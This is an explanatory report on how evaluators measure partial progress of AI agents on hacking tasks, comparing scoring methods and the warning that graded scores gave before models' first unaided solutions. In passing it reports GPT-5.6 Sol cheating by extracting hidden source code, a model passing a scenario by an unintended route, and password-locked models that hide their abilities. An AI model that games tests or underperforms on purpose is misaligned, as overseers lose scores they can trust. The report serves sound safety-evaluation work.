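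In this method, the expert can only choose among actions the model proposed, so they cannot give away the whole solution as an expert writing hints could. With ten proposals, each choice counts as at most 6.8 bits of help. If none of the proposals is useful, the run stops without an estimate. As a last resort in such cases, Phuong's team took a solution written by a person and multiplied the probabilities the model gives to each token of the solution's actions. This counts only one exact wording of one solution, so the result may be many orders of magnitude below the real success rate.

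### Why bits don't convert into a success rate

Choosing even the first proposal adds one bit, so every step at least halves the estimated success rate, however easy the step is. A task with 14 trivial steps requires 14 bits, which implies a success rate of 1 in 16,384. A task with two steps, where only the tenth proposal is useful at each step, requires 13.6 bits, or 1 in 12,100. The task with trivial steps is therefore rated as slightly harder.

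No formula for converting bits into success rates can fix this. Anyone can add trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task until it requires as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks would still have very different success rates, but a formula based only on bits would predict the same rate for both. Different assumed probabilities might reduce the problem but would not remove it.

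Højmark and colleagues describe the method as importance sampling with the wrong correction. If almost every proposal would make progress, the step should barely lower the estimate, but the method at least halves it. The size of the error depends on how hard the step is. The figures below assume that useful and useless proposals come in random order and that the expert can read as many as necessary.

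| Share of proposals that make progress | Correct factor for the step | Average factor under expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0096 |

The method's estimates are nearly right for hard steps but badly wrong for easy ones, and the errors multiply across steps. If a task has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the success rate for the whole task is 35%, but the method's average estimate is 0.05%.

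A short list can also make a hard step look easier than it is. If 1% of proposals make progress, a list of ten contains a useful one less than 10% of the time. The other runs have no bit count, and an evaluator who discards them will on average estimate that about 9% of proposals make progress, which is nine times the true rate.

The count also depends on the expert. It is 2.6 bits if the expert accepts the second proposal, but 4.9 bits if a stricter expert waits for the fifth. The list of choices is often more useful than the total. In the booking example, the choices were 1, 3, 1, 2, so the agent had the most trouble with the airport code.

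### The test on ten tasks

Højmark's team tried the method on the ten tasks they had used to test milestone estimates, with ten proposals per step and three supervised runs per task. They also tried a replacement of their own, the Expert Completion Ratio. Six of the tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Full runs with all milestones in order | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
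| Repeated doubling | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |
| Food sales spreadsheet | 73% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Volume of freon | 58% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Folder puzzles | 46% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 27% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| Changing a small program twice | 1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Expert best-of-N gave estimates that were too low on all ten tasks, and none was above 14%. It also ranked tasks in the wrong order, giving a lower estimate for the doubling task, which the agent nearly always completed, than for the programming task, which the agent completed once in 100 runs.

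The 0.4% for doubling is about 1 in 256, the score for eight steps when the expert takes the first proposal every time. An agent that needed no help would get the same score.

### The Expert Completion Ratio

In the replacement method, the expert counts how many of the ten proposals would make progress, then continues from the best one. If four would, the step has an estimated success rate of 40%. The evaluator multiplies the rates for all the steps to get an estimate for the whole task. If the counts for the flight search were 9, 4, 10 and 5, the estimate would be 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 18%. Duplicates stay in the list because the agent would often take an action that appears six times in ten.

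The exact calculation also allows for a small chance of failure at steps where all ten proposals were good. The milestone method's assumption that all pass rates are equally likely beforehand would be too pessimistic here. It would put the chance of success at each such step at 11/12, and ten of these steps would reduce the overall estimate to 42%. The team chose a much weaker assumption, which puts the chance at each such step at 99.8%.

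Across the ten tasks, the Expert Completion Ratio's estimates differed from the strict success rates by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 43 for expert best-of-N. The milestone estimates differed by about 4 points, but they used 100 attempts at each milestone instead of three supervised runs. When only the final answer counted, the Expert Completion Ratio was too low on eight of the ten tasks, and its average error rose to 20 points. On the freon task, it estimated a 24% success rate, while 91% of full runs ended with the right answer.

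The method gives low estimates partly because it assumes an agent can never recover from an unhelpful action. If three of ten proposals make progress, and an agent that takes one of the other seven recovers half the time, its real chance of getting past the step is 65%, but the expert records 30%. This error will probably grow as models get better at correcting themselves.

The method can also overestimate, because it assumes that all useful actions leave the agent equally well placed. If five of ten proposals make progress at one step and one of ten does at the next, the estimate is 5%. But the expert continued from the best of the five, and if the other four lead to dead ends, the real rate is 1%.

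The ten tasks were mostly too easy to test either method on rare successes. If one proposal in a thousand makes progress at some step, a list of ten will contain no such proposal 99% of the time, and the Expert Completion Ratio for the whole run is then zero. Longer lists would help, but the expert's time soon becomes the limit, since a run of 50 steps already requires reading 500 proposals at ten per step.

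### Failures that anyone could fix

Expert best-of-N counts the help given at every step, but some help seems too trivial to count. If the booking agent finds the right flight and then waits for a confirmation that nobody is there to give, someone who knows nothing about flights could tell it to carry on.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published guidance on such failures in March 2024. Evaluators should first give the model good tools and basic training for work as an agent. They then sort the remaining failures:

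| Kind of failure | Examples | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small, general fix would remove it | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or gives up with most of its budget left | Fix it and rerun, repair it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff: a fix for this task could do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on practice tasks and leave whatever remains |

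The reasoning is that a determined user, or someone who stole the model, could easily remove the spurious failures, so a score that includes them would understate the risk.

A behavioural failure should count as spurious only if an attentive person without special knowledge could notice and correct it. It should also recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are. A failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious only if one standard note, added to every task, would supply that knowledge. Such a note would include today's date but not the fact that one airline's search form needs a three-letter code, so a failure caused by not knowing about the code counts as real.

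How an evaluator treats spurious failures can change the score a lot. Suppose two of ten booking runs succeed, three stop because of a spurious failure and five fail for real. The raw score is 20%. Counting the three interrupted runs as successes raises it to 50%, but this assumes that everything after the interruption would have gone well. If the evaluator fixes the problem and the three new runs succeed as often as the other seven did, the expected score is about 29%. Rerunning measures ability better, but counting the interrupted runs as successes is a cautious choice for a safety limit.

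Sorting failures gives evaluators a lot of discretion, and the guidance is mostly meant to stop them from using it to make a model look safe. Excluding or rerunning attempts must not lower the total score. Evaluators who suspect a success was undeserved may change the task and rerun it only if there is a clear bug, or if people who retry the task find it much easier than before. The guidance also suggests testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which hides its abilities until it is given a password. A good procedure should produce the same score with and without the lock.

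METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it published them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure are distinct. METR labelled the collection version 0.1, and its list of updates up to November 2026 contains no revised edition.

METR's testing routine still reflects this idea. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, using these to choose the agent software and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set and check the results for cheating and for runs that needed more tokens.

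This can be slow, and sometimes too many failures remain unexplained. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the abilities of o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, because many of their failures still looked fixable after METR had improved the agent software.

A later evaluation suggests how much these decisions matter. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it was predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. Removing seven tasks where failures seemed spurious, for example because the instructions were ambiguous, raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. The estimate for the older GPT-5 also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR described the procedure as highly biased because staff had looked for faults only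 in failed runs, which could reveal reasons to raise a score but not to lower it.

Undeserved successes have since become the larger problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. An evaluator who repairs failures should therefore also publish the raw score and say how many runs changed and why.

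### People who direct the agent

Some tests let a person give the agent instructions during the run, which is closer to how people use agents at work. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) compared runs with and without such instructions on 33 hacking tasks. Twenty-two were exercises like those in a security course, and 11 used real weaknesses made public between 2014 and 2024. The model was GPT-4o, so the scores are out of date.

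| Tasks | Agent alone | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Course exercises (22) | 27% | 59% |
| Real weaknesses (11) | 9% | 73% |
| All (33) | 21% | 64% |

The person gave the agent one subtask at a time, such as finding the target machine or breaking in as a certain user. The agent worked on it alone, then wrote a report, which the person used to decide on the next instruction. This let the person respond to the agent's mistakes, which fixed hints cannot do. In one example, the person told the agent that it had exploited a weakness incorrectly, did not yet have full control of the machine, and should correct the error.

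The milestones show where the help made a difference. Working alone on the real weaknesses, the agent always found the target machine, but it identified the vulnerable application in only 55% of the tasks. When it did, it picked the right attack 83% of the time. With a person directing it, the agent completed all of these stages in every task. On its own, it had therefore struggled more to examine the target closely enough than to use what it found.

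Splitting the work into subtasks helped much less on the four cryptography tasks, where the agent went from no successes to one. On the task it newly solved, the agent had already recovered the key on its own but had missed the last two characters of the answer.

Some of the gain may have come from the software rather than the person's knowledge. The software cleared the agent's memory after each subtask and kept only the report, which Gioacchini and colleagues believe helped the agent focus. A developer can build in better memory management without an expert present. A third set of runs, in which the agent divided up the task itself and cleared its memory in the same way, would show how much of the gain came from the person.

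The progress scores of failed runs are hard to compare here because different runs fail once the agent has help. On the five tasks about access rights, successes rose from one to four with help, but average progress in the failed runs fell from 49% to 44%. The average fell because the one remaining failure was on a task where the agent did not get far, not because the agent got worse.

The 64% figure also doesn't measure how dangerous the model would be in the hands of a beginner, because the person directing it may have been able to solve the tasks without it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists a separate kind of test for this, the human uplift trial, which measures how far a participant can get with an AI system's help. To find out how much the AI contributed, the evaluator also needs to know what similar people achieve without it.

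### Hint counts in tutoring software

Education researchers have asked whether the help a learner needs predicts later unaided performance. Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger (2009) studied this in *Addressing the Assessment Challenge with an Online System that Tutors as it Assesses*, using ASSISTments, a mathematics program for schools. When pupils could not solve a problem, the program offered hints and broke the problem into smaller questions. The researchers used the program's records to predict scores on the state's end-of-year exam, which pupils took without help.

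Predictions based on how pupils worked with the program, including the hints they asked for and the attempts they made, were more accurate than predictions based only on whether their first answers were right.

Counts of help may therefore also separate agents that all score zero, but the more useful lesson is probably how the researchers weighted the hints. Expert best-of-N weights each choice by a formula fixed before anyone has seen a result, whereas the education researchers fitted their weights to exam scores. An evaluator could do the same with a range of models, by recording how much help each one needed on some tasks and how often it later completed similar tasks alone. Those weights would still need testing on newer models, because a relationship found among weak models may not hold for stronger ones.

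The comparison has limits. Pupils learn from hints, so the hints may partly predict how fast a pupil learns, whereas a model's weights don't change between runs unless someone trains it. Pupils also decide when to ask, and some click through to the answer out of impatience. Similarly, if an agent can request help whenever it likes, a model that asks readily will look less able than one that keeps trying. The evaluator can avoid this by deciding when to help, using the same rule for every model.

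## Whether graded scores warn earlier than pass/fail scores

On hacking tests, graded scores have usually risen before any model finished the task unaided, typically two to seven months earlier. They have been less useful for predicting which task a model would solve next, or when.

Graded scores give a useful early warning only if they rise long enough before the first solution to leave time to prepare. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's safeguards against misuse for hacking took several teams months of work, so a few weeks' notice would have been too little. Graded scores should also produce few false alarms, meaning tasks on which scores rise but no model then succeeds. False alarms are hard to count because people tend to look up a task's earlier scores after a model has solved it.

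The dates are also imprecise, because developers test models before releasing them and outsiders often learn the results later. Each lead time below is measured from one calendar month to another, using the month when a model was released or a result was reported, so it could be off by several weeks.

### The 32-step network attack

AISI's test The Last Ones has an unusually long record of graded scores on a single task. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. Nobody defends the network, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm.

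*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on the test, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None completed the attack, and the best single run completed 22 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* later reported the first complete attacks, by a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

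| Model | Released | Tokens per run | Average steps | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The graded score rose before the pass/fail score would have. The average number of steps at the smaller budget grew almost sixfold over a period when every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero on a pass/fail measure.

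How much warning the graded score gave depends on what counts as a clear rise. If the threshold had been an average of half the steps, Opus 4.6 would have reached it two months before the first solution with 100 million tokens, but not with 10 million. A threshold of ten steps would have given more warning. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* places Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, level with a model that stalled after about 11 steps, which implies about five months' warning. The public had at most two months, because the paper includes a model from February 2026 and so can't have come out before then.

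The scores were little use for predicting the date of the first success. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the average at 10 million tokens rose by 0.45 steps a month. At that pace, it would reach the maximum of 32 in early 2030. If it instead kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would reach 32 in early 2027. Applying that percentage growth to the 16 steps that Opus 4.6 completed with the larger budget gives about September 2026. These forecasts are crude, and a first success normally comes before the average reaches the maximum. But they span three and a half years, and the earliest is five months too late.

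#### Steps and expert hours

Progress also looked greater when measured in steps than in hours. The best early run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps made up only about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need, by the paper's estimate. That averages about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten.

AISI later raised its estimate of the expert's time for the whole attack from 14 hours to 20. The best early run had covered 30% of the expert's work if all six extra hours belong to the last ten steps, and 60% if they all belong to the first 22. The time estimates are therefore too uncertain to show precisely how far an agent has got.

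The averages also don't show where the improvement in April came from. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in ten runs. Three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the difference between the models therefore came from runs that got through the late part of the attack, which earlier averages had barely measured.

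Once a model had finished the attack, success rates rose quickly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs, and by May AISI was reporting three in ten. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten runs. AISI notes that a later version of the same model can bring a large gain, so an evaluator who waits for the next product launch to retest may miss it.

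#### What larger budgets reveal

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the paper found no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needed no special skill to get this gain. For Opus 4.6, ten times as many tokens added about six steps.

A run of that length cost about $85. If another tenfold increase in tokens had added another six steps, Opus 4.6 would have averaged 22 steps at about $850 a run. Mythos Preview reached that average two months later with a tenth as many tokens. Testing the current model with a very large budget might therefore indicate how the next one will perform. This is only an extrapolation, and a larger budget wouldn't get a model past a step it can't do.

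Rapid early progress is a poor predictor of later progress. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it) from June 2026, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that you can't tell from such a progress curve whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. A curve that is still rising at the end of the token budget is probably more informative. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes older models such as GPT-4o levelling off early, while Mythos Preview and a version of GPT-5.5 climbed steeply after the first million tokens.

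### The seven-step industrial attack

AISI's other long test, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In the comparison that ended in February 2026, the newest models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed to complete the attack. By May, the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten runs.

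The graded score rose about three months before the pass/fail score, because the newest models were the first to complete any steps reliably. But few people would have taken 1.4 steps out of seven as a sign that a solution was near. An alarm set at half the steps would not have gone off in February, even for the best run.

The scale also has only seven steps, so an agent can get much better at a large step without finishing it, and its score won't change. The 32-step test had more points at which an improvement could raise the score.

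Two other pieces of evidence were better warnings than the average. The first version of Mythos Preview had just completed a long attack on an ordinary company network, and it got stuck in Cooling Tower on the sections that involve ordinary computers, so the test did not show what it could do with industrial equipment. AISI said at the time that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks. From these facts, a reader in April could have suspected that a modest improvement would be enough. That would have given about a month's notice, though the connection is easier to see in hindsight.

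### OpenAI's scenarios, solved with less and less help

Varying the level of help gave a clearer signal in OpenAI's simulated networks, at least for one scenario. In April 2025, o3 and o4-mini could attack the online shop (Online Retailer) and the simpler two-machine network (Simple Privilege Escalation) only when given part of the code. OpenAI's later safety reports show how that changed.

| Report | Model | Simple Privilege Escalation | Online Retailer |
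|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Solved with code | Solved with code |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Solved with code | Solved with code |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Solved alone in 2 of 30 runs | Solved with a rough plan |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Solved alone | Solved alone |

On Online Retailer, models first succeeded with the help of code seven months before they succeeded with no help. They first succeeded with the help of a plan three months before. An evaluator would hope to see this pattern from assistance levels.

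#### A missed signal in July

On the simpler network, milestones gave some warning in April 2025, when o4-mini reached every recorded milestone alone and failed only at the final weakness. Three months later, ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer, got slightly further than o3 but not as far as o4-mini. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) concluded that the milestones and other results showed "minimal capability difference" from earlier models.

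In August, OpenAI retested ChatGPT agent with 30 runs instead of the 16 it used in July, and the agent solved the network once. If its true success rate was one in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing all 16 July runs. The agent could probably already solve the network in July, but neither the pass/fail score nor the milestones showed this.

The milestone ranking also did little to help predict which model would succeed. ChatGPT agent succeeded although o4-mini had got further, but o4-mini was not included in the August comparison and might also have succeeded with more runs. gpt-5-thinking-mini succeeded twice, while the larger gpt-5-thinking never did. OpenAI attributes this to the larger model typically working for a shorter time, but with so few successes, the difference could also be luck.

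#### What hints predicted about other scenarios

By August 2025, OpenAI had five scenarios. With hints, gpt-5-thinking-mini solved four of them, and by November each of those four had been solved without hints by at least one model. OpenAI removed the fifth, Taint Shared Content, from the November comparison to recalibrate it. That December, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) listed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as having passed it. Recalibration may have made the scenario easier, but models had solved all five within four months, so success with hints did not help identify which ones models would soon solve.

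A model that passes two simpler scenarios may soon pass one that combines them, which gives a different kind of warning. Medium Command and Control requires the agent to keep an unreliable connection to one machine while it gains full control of another. In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed both simpler scenarios but failed the combination. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the combination in February 2026.

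Success with hints also came before unaided success on Binary Exploitation, in which the agent has to reverse-engineer a modified program and use what it finds to break into a server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses they needed, while GPT-5.3-Codex found the attack by itself. OpenAI did not publish when the earlier models first succeeded with the addresses, so outsiders cannot calculate the lead time.

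A model can do well on the components of a task without soon succeeding at the whole. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, describes a "composition gap" in GPT-5.2-Codex in its *Model Evaluation*. The model succeeded in about 80% of attempts at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting weaknesses, but in none of the long scenarios of a test called CyScenarioBench. GPT-5.3-Codex did not solve any of them either, so by February 2026 strong component scores had not been followed by a solution on that test.

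#### Changes to the test

Some of the apparent progress came from changes in how OpenAI ran the tests. OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max continue its work across up to ten context windows (a context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once). The company considers this ability to work for longer one of the main causes of the improvement.

Irregular tested the same model without making full use of it and found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly worse. The model solved none of Irregular's six hard challenges, while GPT-5 solved one. Someone who saw only these results would not have expected the model to solve Online Retailer, because scores from short runs give little warning of what longer runs make possible.

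The pass rule also makes the dates of first solutions uncertain. Since November 2025, a scenario has counted as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 runs. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all 16 runs 44% of the time, so the first recorded pass can easily come from a later model than the first one able to solve the scenario. In December, two newer models failed two scenarios that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed. GPT-5.2-Codex passed another scenario, Leaked Token, by a route that OpenAI had not intended. After OpenAI closed that route, GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario.

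The overall pass rate is even less suitable for following progress, because the set of scenarios keeps growing. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine of 11 scenarios (81.8%) in the December report and nine of 15 (60%) in the February one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 (80%) in February, but comparing that rate with the older model's 81.8% from December would suggest no progress.

### Cybench and private hard tasks

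Unaided scores on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking tasks with guiding questions, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Most models still scored below 25% in late 2024, and scores rose sharply only in the second half of 2025.

In the 2024 experiments, models answered up to 47% of the guiding questions but found at most 17.5% of the flags. If the high score on guiding questions counts as a warning, it came roughly a year before the rise in flags found. But there were no earlier scores to compare it with, so nobody could have known whether it was rising. The more direct measure, how often models found the flag after answering the earlier questions, was barely higher than the unaided score.

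Scores on the guiding questions may have been an early sign of which kind of model would do well on Cybench. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the most questions, although it found fewer flags than two other models. It was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and later reasoning models solved most of Cybench. This could easily be a coincidence, since o1-preview led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only three percentage points and each model had one attempt per task.

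Lead times for individual Cybench tasks would be more convincing, but Irregular's history contains only total scores, some of them from subsets of the tasks. The tasks are also public, and some older models' scores had to be lowered because the models had seen solutions in training.

On Irregular's hard tasks, models scored near zero until the middle of 2025 and then about 60% by late autumn. Leaked solutions are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the tasks are private. Scores on the easy and medium tasks had been improving steadily for 18 months, so pass/fail scores on easier tasks gave an early warning without any partial credit.

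### Comparing the lead times

| Task | Graded signal | First unaided solution | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 averages half the steps, February 2026 | April 2026 | 2 months |
| Cooling Tower | Newest models average up to 1.4 of 7 steps, February 2026 | Reported in May 2026 | 3 months, if so low a score counts |
| Simple Privilege Escalation | o4-mini reaches every recorded milestone, April 2025 | Reported in August 2025 | 4 months |
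| Online Retailer | Models succeed with code, April 2025 | November 2025 | 7 months |
| Online Retailer | A model succeeds with a plan, August 2025 | November 2025 | 3 months |
| Medium Command and Control | A model solves both simpler scenarios, November 2025 | February 2026 | 3 months |
| Cybench as a whole | Models answer up to 47% of the questions, 2024 | Sharp rise in the second half of 2025 | Roughly a year |

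Most of these lead times are about as long as it takes to build safeguards, so they would have been useful only to someone who acted on the first signal. The table also makes early warning look easier than it was, because it includes only signals that turned out to precede a solution. An evaluator who had to choose the signals in advance would probably have done worse.

Pass/fail scores on other tasks often gave a comparable warning. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks, which test single hacking skills. The first success therefore came about a year before the first complete run of The Last Ones. In results reported by Digital Watch, the two models that had finished The Last Ones were also well ahead on expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

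AISI also combines pass/fail results into a time horizon like METR's, but for 80% reliability instead of 50%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. Much like the step counts, the trends correctly showed that models were improving but underestimated how fast.

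This method also has limits. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they can no longer measure how much better its successors are. Short tasks also test one skill at a time, while The Last Ones requires an agent to connect dozens of steps across many machines, so a graded score on The Last Ones is more direct evidence of that ability.

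Pass/fail trends have worked well for forecasting elsewhere. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a largely correct forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. A trend across hundreds of tasks is smoother than the history of a single one, but it doesn't show when a model will solve a particular unsolved task.

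### How developers used the results

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared the thresholds that its members have set for hacking. Most concern models that could help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that could carry out complete attacks by themselves. None of the thresholds it lists is a number of steps or a test score. Several depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", so developers have to judge what a test result implies.

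Tests that offer different levels of help are more relevant to the first danger, and unaided runs to the second. OpenAI's "High" threshold mainly concerns the second danger. A model reaches it by removing existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important weaknesses.

In April 2025, OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini were below this threshold. Both models needed code to solve the scenarios, and neither did well enough on professional-level hacking challenges. Given 12 attempts at each challenge, o3 solved 59% and o4-mini 41%. OpenAI expected later models to do better on the two scenarios and had begun building harder ones. The graded results therefore prompted some preparation, but OpenAI used them mainly as a reason not to classify the models as dangerous.

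OpenAI's reasons for placing its models below the threshold changed as the models improved. In August, it called the results of gpt-5-thinking-mini technically impressive but insufficient, because the one scenario the model solved alone was simple and it needed considerable help with the others. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved Online Retailer and most of the other scenarios without help. OpenAI still placed it below the threshold, partly because it was not consistent enough at attacking web applications. OpenAI also said that its simulated networks had no defenders and were tidier than real ones.

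Each of these reasons is defensible, and a simulated network without defenders is easier than the targets in the threshold. Taken in order, though, they show that when a model solved a task that earlier models' failures had made evidence of safety, that alone did not change the decision. A developer that treats a task as a warning should decide beforehand how it will respond when a model solves it, and how it will respond when the model needs hints to do so.

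In December 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5.2-Codex below its High threshold but expected models to cross it soon. Seven weeks later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model was that capable, but could no longer rule it out because the model had passed what the company calls "canary thresholds" on all three kinds of hacking test it used. Three of the 15 scenarios were still unsolved. The decision came almost ten months after models had first solved Online Retailer with code.

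Canary thresholds are another way to get an early warning. The developer chooses tasks that are easier than the dangerous ones and takes precautions when a model passes them, instead of giving partial credit on tasks as hard as the dangerous ones. This gives the developer a definite point at which to act, without first having to prove that the model is dangerous. But the developer is guessing how much more a model that passes the easier tasks would have to improve before it became dangerous.

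Outsiders now have less graded evidence from OpenAI than they did in 2025. In August 2025 the company stopped running the tests in which models were given code, because that much help had made the task too easy. Since November, its published tables have given only a pass or a fail for each scenario. The table therefore doesn't show how close GPT-5.3-Codex came to finishing the three remaining scenarios, which it failed.

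The results led AISI to plan harder tests, on networks with monitoring and active defences, because undefended networks will soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models. AISI has also pointed to a second warning period, between when a closed model first solves a task and when anyone can download an equally capable model, so even a pass/fail score gives defenders worried about open models some notice. In July 2026 AISI estimated this period at four to seven months, but cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump of April.

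### Whether graded scores predict success across many tasks

A handful of hacking tests can't establish how reliable graded scores are as a warning. That would take a study of many tasks, chosen before anyone knows which ones models will solve. The evaluator would decide in advance what score counts as a warning, test successive models with the same budget and software, and keep tracking the tasks that stay unsolved.

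Suppose an evaluator follows 20 unsolved tasks and flags a task once a model completes half its steps. The evaluator flags eight tasks. Within six months, models solve six of those eight and three of the other 12.

| | Solved within six months | Still unsolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| No alarm | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The alarm was informative, because 75% of the tasks that triggered it were solved, compared with 45% of the whole set. However, a third of the solutions came without an alarm. If models had instead solved 19 of the 20 tasks, almost every alarm would have been right, but the evaluator would have learnt almost nothing from them.

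OpenAI's five scenarios from August 2025 are close to that second case. Someone who ignored the milestones and hints and predicted that models would solve all five by the end of the year would have been right. When progress is this fast, a graded score should count as a warning only if it predicts better than that simple assumption.

It is unclear whether anyone has run such a study on agents, but some narrower results are encouraging. Van Adrichem and colleagues made fairly accurate forecasts from hinted scores, but only for questions that take a single response. In work by Yu and colleagues, replayed software repairs predicted which base models would become the best agents, but ranking models is easier than predicting when one of them will first solve a given task.

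However, the training experiment by Ma, Zhu and colleagues showed that partial scores and task completion can move in opposite directions, at least when partial credit is part of the training.

Developers have the most reason to rely on graded scores when the scores are high or rising. On The Last Ones and Online Retailer, graded scores showed progress while the pass/fail score was still zero, and the levels of help also showed what the models lacked. If a developer starts building safeguards at that point and the warning turns out to be false, relatively little of the work is wasted, because the developer will probably need the safeguards for a later model anyway.

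The case against graded scores as an early warning is strongest when the scores are low. Within about three months, results on Cooling Tower rose from an average of at most 1.4 steps to complete attacks, and ChatGPT agent solved a network on which milestone scores had shown almost no improvement. A developer that waited for a high graded score before preparing would have been too late both times. A low score is even less reassuring if the evaluator used a small token budget or gave the agent only a few runs.

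AISI and OpenAI already have most of the data needed to test whether graded scores warn earlier than pass/fail scores. For each model and unsolved task, they would need to publish the test date, the token budget, the number of runs and the furthest milestone reached in each run, including for tasks where scores have stopped rising. Researchers could then try different alarm levels on the older models' results and check them against the newer models' results.
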